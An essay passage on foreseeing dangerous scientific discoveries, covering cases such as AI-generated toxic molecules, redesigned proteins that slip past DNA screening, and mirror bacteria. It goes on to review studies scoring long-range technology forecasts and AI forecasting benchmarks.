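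Fabio Urbina and his colleagues write in *Dual use of artificial intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) that they had never considered that their software could be misused. They knew vaguely that work with pathogens and toxic chemicals raised security concerns, but they worked mainly on computers and did not think this applied to them. To prepare a talk, they used the software to look for toxic molecules. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons that were not in its training data, and others were new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

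The researchers did not make any of the molecules. The predictions may often be wrong, and an attacker would still need ingredients, which are often controlled, and the skill to make the substance without being poisoned. Governments that want chemical weapons already know of very lethal ones. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI had made an attack much easier. It is better evidence of the limits of foresight, because experienced scientists had built and used the software for years without noticing an obvious way to misuse it.

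The danger did not surprise everyone, though. The Swiss laboratory had guessed that drug-design software might be misused, although it did not know how this particular software worked. The laboratory's job was to ask such questions, whereas Urbina's company had every reason to think about cures. Finding the danger took both the laboratory's question and the company's software.

Urbina and colleagues suggested that companies control access to such models, that universities teach students about misuse, and that scientists have a hotline for reporting concerns to the authorities.

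### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

Many companies that make custom DNA for scientists compare each order with known dangerous sequences, and they decline or investigate suspicious orders. They have had to adjust this screening as biology advanced. For example, biologists had thought it infeasible to make a virus as large as smallpox from synthetic DNA until a Canadian team reported in 2018 that it had made horsepox, a related virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that the US government and the companies then considered how to strengthen the screening.

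Screening software generally looks for sequences that resemble those of dangerous proteins, but new AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence changes a great deal while its shape, and perhaps its function, stays much the same. In 2023 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and others at Microsoft began testing whether the software would miss redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. They describe the work in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

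Wittmann and colleagues generated tens of thousands of redesigned versions of 72 proteins, on computers only, and submitted them to four screening programs, which missed many of them. Before publishing, they told the software's suppliers about the problem, as security researchers do when they find a flaw, and worked with them on repairs for about ten months. The repaired programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

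The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, and an independent organization controls who can see the most sensitive data. Some danger remains because the repaired software still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work, some companies may not screen their orders at all, and better design tools may produce proteins that the software cannot detect. But nobody made the proteins in this study, so it is uncertain how many would have worked.

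Restricting data can also stop other scientists from checking a claim. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize, and withheld its genetic sequence until someone developed a treatment. Lewis and colleagues point out that withholding the sequence also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later examined the bacteria, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. The protein team reduced this problem by sharing its results early with the suppliers, who had the ability and a reason to check them.

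### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules could come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and use right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would have the reversed form of every such molecule. Chemists have made some mirror-image molecules for decades, and several are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

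The group's argument, set out in an accompanying report of 299 pages, starts from the fact that many biological defences recognize molecules by their shape:

1. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and other predators might not be able to digest it.
2. The immune systems of people, animals and plants would probably fail to recognize it properly.
3. Most antibiotics would have little or no effect on it.
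4. If it could find enough food, it might therefore spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in many species.

The first step follows fairly directly from chemistry. The last step is much less certain, because a mirror bacterium could use fewer of the nutrients around it. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the report. No one can confirm the whole argument without making the organism, which the scientists want to prevent.

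The scientists who warned about mirror life estimated that the ability to create it was at least a decade away, but people had thought of mirror life long before the warning. In 2010 a journalist from *WIRED* asked the geneticist George Church about mirror pathogens, and his first answer was that they could not infect us. Church later signed the warning. According to the online essay *biological risk from the mirror world*, most of the scientists involved were sceptical at first, and nobody had seriously studied the threat to the immune system until recently.

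Some of the scientists who signed the warning about mirror life had been trying to make mirror cells. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, together worth nearly $4 million, "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Two of the signers, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had once hoped to help create mirror life. They were experts and much of the relevant biology was already public, so their change of mind suggests that earlier researchers could have foreseen the danger but hadn't examined the question closely enough.

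### Decisions since the warning

Official bodies responded unusually fast for a danger that remains hypothetical. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board said that countries should set up international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a *Straits Times* opinion article by hosts of a conference on the subject in Singapore that September. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. *Danger in the mirror*, in *The Biologist*, reports that the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

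The strongest decision so far is a United States Government (2026) policy, issued on 20 July, that prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society, and it explicitly includes creating mirror organisms. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*, the policy replaces four earlier frameworks and moves away from regulating a list of named pathogens.

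The policy tries to deal with surprises too. Scientists must assess the risks before they apply for funding, and an independent body reviews any proposal that might produce a dangerous result. If an experiment unexpectedly produces one, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognize and report it, they and their institutions can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The mousepox proposal would probably have gone to the independent body, provided someone had seen how a mouse virus could matter to people.

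Urbina's study would not have fallen under the policy, because it concerned chemicals. The policy also exempts most purely computational biology, even work that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The White House will instead convene a group to monitor how AI is changing biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy only encourages institutions that receive no federal research money to follow its rules. There is no binding global ban on mirror life.

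RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that a lasting ban would need the support of other scientific powers, especially China. It also rejects secrecy, because the materials and skills are already spread around the world. Publishing the warning was risky because any would-be attacker could learn from it which organism to make. But no attacker could make one soon, and some of the people closest to making one stopped because of the publicity.

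### The dispute over mirror biology

Much of the disagreement is about which research to restrict. The biochemist Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules in China, argued in *Nature* in September 2025 that fears about mirror bacteria must be balanced against the medical benefits of studying mirror-image molecules. The post *Mirror Life* (2025) places his article in a wider debate about where to draw red lines.

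A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror-image version could make mirror-image drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists think nobody should make mirror ribosomes, while others want to keep working on them.

The danger itself is also uncertain. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article, British scientific advisers noted that mirror molecules might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. That is a reason to think a catastrophe less likely, but there is still a case for a ban on creating the organism, because mirror life offers hardly any practical benefit that mirror molecules do not.

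The estimate of at least a decade could also prove too long. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported assembling a synthetic cell from non-living components. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, but making one would require similar skills. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that sufficiently powerful AI could shorten the time considerably.

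### Accident, testing and reasoning

| Case | What the researchers wanted | What revealed the danger | Did they expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | A contraceptive for mice | Accident | They had called a lethal virus possible but unlikely |
| Bird flu, 2011–12 | To learn whether the virus could spread between mammals | Deliberate testing | They knew the danger, but the result was in doubt |
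| Toxic molecules, 2022 | New drugs, and then material for a talk on misuse | An outsider's question, followed by a test | Not until someone asked |
| Redesigned proteins, 2025 | To find weaknesses in DNA screening | Deliberate testing | They suspected it |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | To assess the risks of mirror life | Reasoning from known biology | Most were sceptical at first |

People have the least time to prepare for a danger created by accident, because it already exists when anyone notices it. Testing whether a danger is possible can also create it. In Undark's *Should We Make Viruses More Dangerous* (2025), a microbiologist imagines a virus that has jumped from one animal species to another. To find out whether it might spread to more species, researchers might adapt it to grow in those species' cells, which would itself extend its range. The influenza teams created the danger they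 were investigating in much the same way.

The toxic-molecule and protein studies were much safer because the researchers tested software and never made the substances. The protein team could also send its result to the screening companies, which could repair their programs. Fouchier and Kawaoka could only tell health authorities what to look for, and Urbina's team found a general weakness that no single supplier could fix.

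Reasoning ahead gave by far the longest warning, but it depends on someone deciding to look for the danger. Scientists had the idea of mirror life long before anyone worked out how it would affect immunity. An argument is also easier to ignore than an experiment that killed mice, though most funders and governments have not ignored the argument about mirror life. A guardian that reasons ahead about every possible organism would presumably produce many warnings that nobody could check, and it would have to persuade people to give up research because of them.

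### The five questions

| Question | The four findings | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| What will it do? | Often predictable: three of the four teams had named or suspected the harmful result | Partly: it would probably evade many natural defences, but nobody knows how widely it would spread |
| By what means? | Mostly for the two computer studies, which used existing tools; only partly for the viruses | In outline, though several major steps remain unsolved |
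| When? | No for the viruses; the computer studies could have come as soon as someone thought of trying | At least a decade from 2024, unless AI or other advances shorten it |
| Who will make it? | A short list for bird flu; hardly at all for the others | A short list of specialized laboratories for now, and several of the likeliest scientists have given it up |
| How will people use it, and how will it spread? | Poorly: there is no public evidence that anyone has used any of them in an attack | Unknown: it might spread by accident, whatever its makers intended |

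These answers probably make dangerous findings look more predictable than they are, because all five cases are famous and in each somebody recognized the danger and published it. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who obtained a surprising and possibly hazardous result, threw out their virus stocks and told almost nobody. Nobody knows how many such results there have been, or whether anyone could have predicted them.

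## Long-range technology forecasts checked against what happened

Fifteen years after publishing his list of multiples, Ogburn directed a forecast for the US government, *Technological Trends and National Policy*, published in July 1937. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, it ran to 450,000 words, and President Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise. Inouye and Süsskind (1977), in *“Technological Trends and National Policy,” 1937*, call it the first modern technology assessment.

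Ogburn's committee urged the government to study thirteen inventions it expected to spread soon. The list in Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* includes the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, television, fax, prefabricated houses, car trailers, helicopters, gasoline made from coal, and "tray agriculture" (growing crops in tanks of nutrient solution).

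Most of these inventions spread. Air conditioning, plastics, television and the cotton picker were common in the United States within about thirty years. Fax took longer, tray agriculture remained a niche, and few countries ever made much gasoline from coal. But all the inventions already existed in some form, so the committee was mainly forecasting how people would use them. It was perceptive about their use. The syndicated newspaper article *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions* reports the committee's worry that the cotton picker would send surplus farm workers from the South into northern and western cities, with possibly catastrophic effects on black Americans. Millions of black southerners did move to those cities over the next few decades, although the cotton picker was only one reason.

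The report's thirteen inventions did not include radar, the jet engine, antibiotics, the electronic computer or atomic energy, all of which were in use within ten years. Of these, only atomic energy depended on a scientific discovery that nobody had yet made. British engineers had demonstrated radar in 1935 but kept it secret. Frank Whittle ran a jet engine on a test bench in April 1937, three months before the report came out. Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in a journal in 1929, and Alan Turing had recently published the idea of a general-purpose computing machine.

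The committee concentrated on inventions that were already well developed because earlier inventions had taken decades to become important. It had found that, for the 19 inventions from 1888 to 1913 that people voted most useful, an average of 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use, another 14 before commercial success, and another 12 before the invention became important. If this 50-year average had held, almost everything important in 1960 would have existed as a model or patent by about 1910. But the jet engine went from its first test run to combat in seven years, partly because of World War II.

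### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). He asked eight people with experience in industry and universities to rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant the rater wondered what the forecasters had been thinking.

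Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent passed, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). This rule is quite strict. A forecast that five judges rated 2 and three rated 3 would average 2.4 and fail, even though most of the judges thought it had come true. But the futurist Andy Hines got a similar result when he assessed the same list, judging that 49 per cent had clearly occurred by 2000 and that another 25 per cent were close.

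The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. Human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives were among the lowest rated. When Albright divided the list into nine fields, about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, against 50 per cent or less in every other field. In transport and energy, for example, the economist John Kay points out that Kahn's institute expected giant supersonic jets and several new sources of power. He notes that at the end of the century people were still crossing the Atlantic much as they had in 1969, and most electricity still came from fossil fuels.

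Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected to get much more than 45 per cent right, though even that might be impressive for such ambitious forecasts. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but finds good evidence against this in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener gave those even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means anywhere from 17 to 83 per cent. Each of the 100 "very likely" innovations should therefore have had a chance above 83 per cent. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but it is hard to read the list any other way.

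### Whether and when

Kahn and Wiener gave all their innovations the same deadline, but many forecasts name a year for one event, so we can measure how early or late they were. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied a sample of 300 such forecasts for the US Department of Defense. They called a forecast successful if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's time horizon. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

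About 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. The longer forecasts did worse even though the scoring rule allowed them larger errors. A twenty-year forecast could be off by six years and still count as a success.

Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen. Expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, though often not near the predicted date. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late, so adding a few years to every date would not correct the errors.

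Carie Mullins, one of the co-authors, later followed up by studying forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects that included population and the economy as well as technology. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, but her team could establish what had happened for only 435 and used 423 in the analysis. Trend methods again beat expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the least accurate. She found no difference in accuracy between forecasts of 10 years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. In the earlier study, accuracy dropped at around ten years, where her sample begins, so it may fall over the first decade and then stay low.

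### Military forecasts

The most favourable result for long-range forecasting comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, by the US Army researchers Kott and Perconti (2018). They searched for works from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020 and drew 81 statements from five sets of sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. One statement was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets.

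Ten senior Army scientists then judged the statements that fell within their own expertise. A statement counted as entirely true if anyone in a technologically developed country had a fully tested system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally. The judges could also give partial credit. Most of the scores for a tilt-rotor combat aircraft, for example, were one half. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the subject best.

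*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a summary for the NATO Defense College, gives the accuracy as 76 per cent or better, depending on the definition. This is much higher than Albright's 45 per cent for several reasons. A forecast counted as a success if even one experimental system existed anywhere in the world. Kott and Perconti had also left out statements too vague to judge, and people who write about future weapons often know what armies are already trying to build. On the other hand, Kott and Perconti removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made", which made some forecasts bolder than the forecasters intended.

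The 76 per cent score excludes forecasts about nuclear, chemical and biological warfare, along with any technology too sensitive to judge from public sources. It therefore covers tanks, drones and sensors, but not the weapons that could kill the most people, which matter more to anyone trying to guard against them.

An older Army exercise, the National Research Council's STAR21 study of 1992, did worse. It forecast military technology about 15 years ahead, with some trends reaching 30 years. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (2008), Lyons, Chait and Willcox asked senior Army scientists to review its 104 topics, and the overall grade was about C. The judges in both studies were experienced Army scientists, so the results probably differ more because of the questions than the judges. STAR21 tried to predict how far each field would progress,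 which is harder than predicting whether anyone would build a particular machine.

### Three science-fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well people had predicted the distant future. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to collect and score several hundred predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made in non-fiction and interviews. Arb marked each prediction as right, wrong or unclear, and rated how difficult it had been. Among the predictions with a clear answer, Asimov and Clarke each got a little under half right, and Heinlein about a quarter.

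In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky argued that the record was too good to justify ignoring long-range forecasts altogether, though he did not claim it was excellent. He thought modern forecasts about AI might do better because researchers had surveyed hundreds of experts and spent thousands of hours on reports, whereas the novelists had made their predictions fairly casually.

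The software engineer Dan Luu, by contrast, judged that every futurist he took from a list on Wikipedia had a poor record. Such results depend heavily on how the predictions are marked. Hines reports that Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent of his own predictions were right and only 3 per cent wrong, but Luu counted less than 10 per cent as correct. The choice of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein also somewhat favours the optimistic view of forecasting, since writers who seem prescient are more likely to stay famous.

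Some readers doubted that more effort would help, because people writing official reports want to look respectable, and this may distort their forecasts more than the wish to entertain distorts a novelist's. A little evidence comes from Fye and colleagues, who found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others but had similar success rates. Official caution may therefore make forecasts vaguer without making them much less accurate.

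### Why the scores are hard to interpret

Luke Muehlhauser, who also worked at Open Philanthropy and had commissioned Mullins' study, is the most careful sceptic about these exercises. His *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) argues that we can learn little from the old forecasts about whether long-range forecasting is feasible.

Many long-range technology forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but nobody can say whether a chess computer would count. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, and it was about 10 parts per million too high. But even a precise forecast may be hard to check if nobody kept the right records. A 1980 forecast predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, and Mullins' team couldn't tell from the two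 sources it found whether that was right.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. Someone who is right half the time was well calibrated if they claimed 50 per cent confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90. Words like "likely" do not help much, because people use them for very different levels of confidence. Kahn and Wiener are unusual because readers can work out roughly how confident they were.

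A forecaster can get nearly everything right by predicting only what is already obvious, so a score means little without a baseline, such as what an ordinary educated person would have said at the time or what a simple trend would have suggested. Fye and colleagues and Mullins compared their forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by their method. It is hard to define a random guess about a date. A seven-year window would catch about a third of guesses spread evenly over 20 years, but only 14 per cent of those spread evenly over 50.

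One of the few studies with an obvious baseline concerned mental health care. Kott and Perconti describe how forecasters in 1981 considered 18 possible developments over the next 30 years and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72 per cent. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5 per cent of the time. That is encouraging, but chance is too weak a baseline if some of the nine developments they ruled out were far-fetched.

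Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. Researchers seldom designed studies that could show why one method beat another.

He thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work avoids most of these problems. Tetlock asked experts for probabilities on precise questions about world politics, up to 25 years ahead. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. This is useful evidence for a guardian because it suggests that expert knowledge can help predict decades ahead who will obtain a dangerous technology, although everyone in the study already knew that the technology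 existed.

### What the checks leave out

Nearly all of these studies start with a list of forecasts and count how many came true, so they don't measure what share of later inventions the forecasts included.

Suppose a forecaster lists 100 inventions and 50 of them arrive on time. Over the same period, 40 inventions matter a great deal, and only 10 of these were on the list. The hit rate is 50 per cent, but the coverage is 10/40, or 25 per cent. The other 40 correct forecasts were about minor inventions. If the forecaster adds 100 safe predictions about slightly better batteries and engines, and 90 of them come true, the hit rate rises to 140/200, or 70 per cent, but the coverage stays at 25 per cent.

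If five of the 40 important inventions were dangerous, and dangerous inventions were as easy to foresee as the rest, the list would include 1.25 of the dangerous ones on average. It would have about a 22 per cent chance of including none of them and about one chance in 2,600 of including all five.

Lyons and colleagues came closest to checking coverage, because they asked the Army scientists what STAR21 had missed entirely. The biggest omission was the World Wide Web, followed by the huge growth in internet-connected personal computers. One reviewer also noted that the forecast of an "information explosion" contained nothing on search engines. The Web was already public when STAR21 came out in 1992, but the forecasters either had not noticed it or did not see why it mattered.

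Even this check does not show what share of important technologies the report covered, because the scientists named the gaps they could think of and nobody drew up an independent list to compare with the report. Some of the items they listed as missing were also in another volume of the study.

The omissions were in computing, which is striking because Kahn and Wiener had their best hit rate in computers and communication. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though they could not explain why from their data. A field that is improving quickly gives forecasters many chances to be right by predicting more speed, memory and connections, but it also produces important uses that nobody has listed.

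### Forecasting from trends

Albright wondered whether computing was more predictable because of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many other technologies improve at a fairly steady percentage rate. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used historical data on 53 of them to estimate how reliable such trends are.

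They treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. In each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Taking logarithms turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line. If y is the logarithm of the cost, μ the drift and n the shock, then

y<sub>t+1</sub> = y<sub>t</sub> + μ + n<sub>t+1</sub>

Shocks persist in this model. If a shortage raises the cost this year, the cost starts from that higher level next year. The best forecast for τ years ahead is therefore today's value plus τ times the drift.

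The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. First, there will be τ new shocks. If each has a standard deviation of K and they are independent, their sum has a variance of K²τ. Second, the forecaster does not know the true drift and has to estimate it from m past yearly changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives the typical size of the error:

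standard error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

When the forecast horizon is much shorter than the past record, most of the error comes from accumulated random changes and grows with the square root of time. Once the horizon is longer than the record, uncertainty about the average rate of change matters more, and the error grows almost in proportion to time.

Suppose the logarithm of a technology's cost has fallen by an average of 0.10 a year over 30 years, or about 9.5 per cent a year, and K is 0.15. The central forecast for ten years ahead is e<sup>−1</sup>, or 37 per cent of today's cost. The standard error is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/30), or about 0.55, so one standard error either way multiplies or divides the forecast cost by about 1.7. The table gives the same calculation for other horizons.

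| Years ahead | Central forecast, as a share of today's cost | Range with about a two-thirds chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 78% to 105% |
| 5 | 61% | 42% to 87% |
| 10 | 37% | 21% to 64% |
| 20 | 14% | 6% to 32% |
| 30 | 5% | 2% to 16% |

With five years of data instead of 30, the ten-year range would widen to between 16 and 84 per cent. Farmer and Lafond also allow for shocks that are correlated from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger than in this simple version.

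They tested their method by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened. Once they had adjusted for each technology's volatility and for how far ahead the forecast looked, the errors for very different technologies followed the same distribution. As a demonstration, they forecast the cost of solar panels and showed how to estimate the chance that one technology will outperform another.

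These forecasts answer several of Muehlhauser's complaints because they are precise, come with probabilities, and can be checked against the record. They also provide a baseline for judging experts, whose forecasts add little if they are no more accurate than a trend line.

But the method covers only technologies that already have a price history. An invention that does not yet exist has no past prices from which to estimate a drift. A forecaster could have extrapolated the cost of gas lighting for decades without predicting Edison's lamp.

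Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by tracking the cost of a task rather than of a device. For example, they can plot the cost of reading a human genome without knowing which machine will do it. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, this cost fell at roughly the pace of Moore's law until about 2007, then fell far faster for several years as laboratories switched to a new kind of sequencing machine. Extending the earlier trend would have correctly predicted cheaper sequencing but badly underestimated how fast the cost would fall, because the trend didn't account for the new machines. A guardian could still use such trends to estimate when a known danger will become affordable to more people.

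### Forecasts of AI progress

Kahn and Wiener mostly expected too much, while recent forecasters of AI have expected too little. In the summer and autumn of 2022, a tournament brought together 80 experts on risks to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, reviewed their answers.

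The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Across four questions about AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. The four questions are closely related, so the errors should count as roughly one large mistake rather than four. The superforecasters still did worse than the experts, which is notable because their skill comes partly from assuming that things usually change slowly.

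Knowing about this mistake does not seem to have stopped experts from making it. The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concluded from recent test results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

That makes the panel's longer forecasts harder to interpret. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when panel members expect artificial general intelligence, which the institute defines as AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it arrives before 2100, the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The recent record may not justify moving these dates earlier, because a system can do well on a test long before it can do a whole job, and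 nobody has yet been able to score these experts on a forecast of that kind.

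## AI systems asked to forecast research results

Researchers have also begun to test how well AI systems forecast research results. They collect papers published after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end, turn them into questions, and compare the model's answers with what the papers reported. This avoids some problems with the record of human forecasts, because every model answers the same questions and nobody has to wait decades for the results.

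Someone who already knows the answer has to write each forecasting question, and the wording can reveal part of it. "Will this drug relieve pain in mice by December?" is much easier than "What will pharmacologists discover this year?", because it identifies the drug. The tests differ greatly in how much their questions reveal, so their scores are hard to compare.

### Four kinds of question

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, introduced a test called CUSP. It covers 4,760 events in eight fields between January 2024 and March 2026. The natural-science events come from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI events come from lists of popular papers and records of test scores. An AI model wrote questions from the papers' abstracts, and a second model and human reviewers checked them. There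 are 17,429 questions of four kinds:

- Will a particular advance happen by a given date?
- Which of four methods will make it possible?
- How could someone achieve it? (The model proposes its own method.)
- In which month will it become public?

These correspond roughly to the first three of the five questions: what, by what means and when. CUSP doesn't cover who will make an advance or how people will use it.

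OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best of six models at choosing methods. On events after its August 2025 knowledge cutoff, it picked the right method 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But it correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1 per cent of the time, and the other five models scored between 45 and 53 per cent. When GPT-5.4 proposed its own methods, an AI judge scored their match with what the scientists had done at 3.3 out of 10. GPT-5.4 dated advances 9.5 months too late on average.

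One set of questions concerned painkillers. Morphine and fentanyl activate a protein called the mu opioid receptor, which relieves pain but can also slow breathing. In December 2025 researchers reported drugs that favour one step in the receptor's signalling over another. In mice, one of these drugs strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered that nobody would show this by December 2025, on the grounds that such a narrow finding was unlikely by then. From the list of methods, it chose drugs that activate the receptor more weakly. It predicted that the discovery would come in November 2029.

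### Whether the yes-or-no questions measure foresight

Wu and colleagues conclude that current models have a lot of scientific knowledge but little ability to predict research findings. Their yes-or-no results are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear to be.

They calculated each model's score by averaging its accuracy on the true claims with its accuracy on the false ones. A model that always answered no would score 50 per cent by this method, because it would get every false claim right and every true one wrong. GPT-5.4 was therefore about as good as a coin toss, and not clearly worse than always answering no. They point out that always answering no would get 57.0 per cent, which would beat all six models, but that figure is the share of questions whose correct answer is no (3,656 out of 6,411) and isn't comparable with the models' scores.

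The "false" labels are also doubtful. The question-writing model produced the false claims by altering true ones, and a "no" in the answer key means only that the abstract does not support the claim. In the painkiller case, the altered claim was that a method would show the same signalling preference without strengthening or prolonging pain relief in mice. GPT-5.4 rated this more likely than not, and the answer key marked it false. But drugs often fail to strengthen pain relief, and another laboratory could easily have reported such a failure.

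The comparison with earlier events also suggests a problem with the test. GPT-5.4 did not do much better on events before its cutoff, even though its training data could have covered them. It should have done much better on those events if its main difficulty were predicting the future.

| Question | Before GPT-5.4's cutoff | After it | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 50.3% | 49.1% | 50% |
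| Which method? | 83.0% | 79.2% | 25% |
| Its own method, overall mark out of 10 | 5.04 | 5.04 | – |
| When? (1 means the exact month) | 0.23 | 0.27 | – |

One explanation is that models do not remember individual abstracts in enough detail to use them. To check this, Wu and colleagues let four models search the web with no date limit, so that they could look up the papers. On a sample of 500 events, GPT-5.4 still got only 59.9 per cent of the yes-or-no questions right. The best of the four got 77.9 per cent, so a model can find the answers to many of the questions. GPT-5.4 sometimes found the right paper but overlooked a condition that the question writer had added, such as a limit on the size of metal particles. A forecasting test should not measure this kind of careless reading. If a model can look up the answers and still scores only slightly above chance, its score without searching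 is weak evidence of how well it can forecast.

On a sample of 100 AI events, people answered 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 52.5 per cent with the same background material. That suggests some of the events were predictable. But many had already happened when people took the test, and they may have half-remembered some of the results despite being told to skip any they recognized. GPT-4o was also far from the best model in the study, and its knowledge ended in October 2023.

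### Late dates and plausible methods

The finding that models expect advances too late also needs care, because CUSP contains only advances that had happened by March 2026. For GPT-5.4, these were events from the seven months after its cutoff. This selection would make even a forecaster with accurate probabilities seem to expect advances too late. Suppose a discovery is equally likely to come in any month of the next five years, so the most sensible single guess is 30 months from now. If it comes in the first seven months, the test includes it and the guess looks about two years too late. If it comes in the fourth year, the guess is too early, but the test leaves it out.

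GPT-5.4's average error of 9.5 months also makes its dates look more accurate than they were. Only 54 per cent fell within two years of the correct month, so dates that were much too early probably offset dates that were much too late.

The researchers' test with web search restricted to material from before the cutoff gives better evidence of a real limit on forecasting. GPT-5.4's date score on later events rose only from 0.24 to 0.31 with the restricted search, while unrestricted search raised it to 0.75. The restricted search did not help at all on the choice of method.

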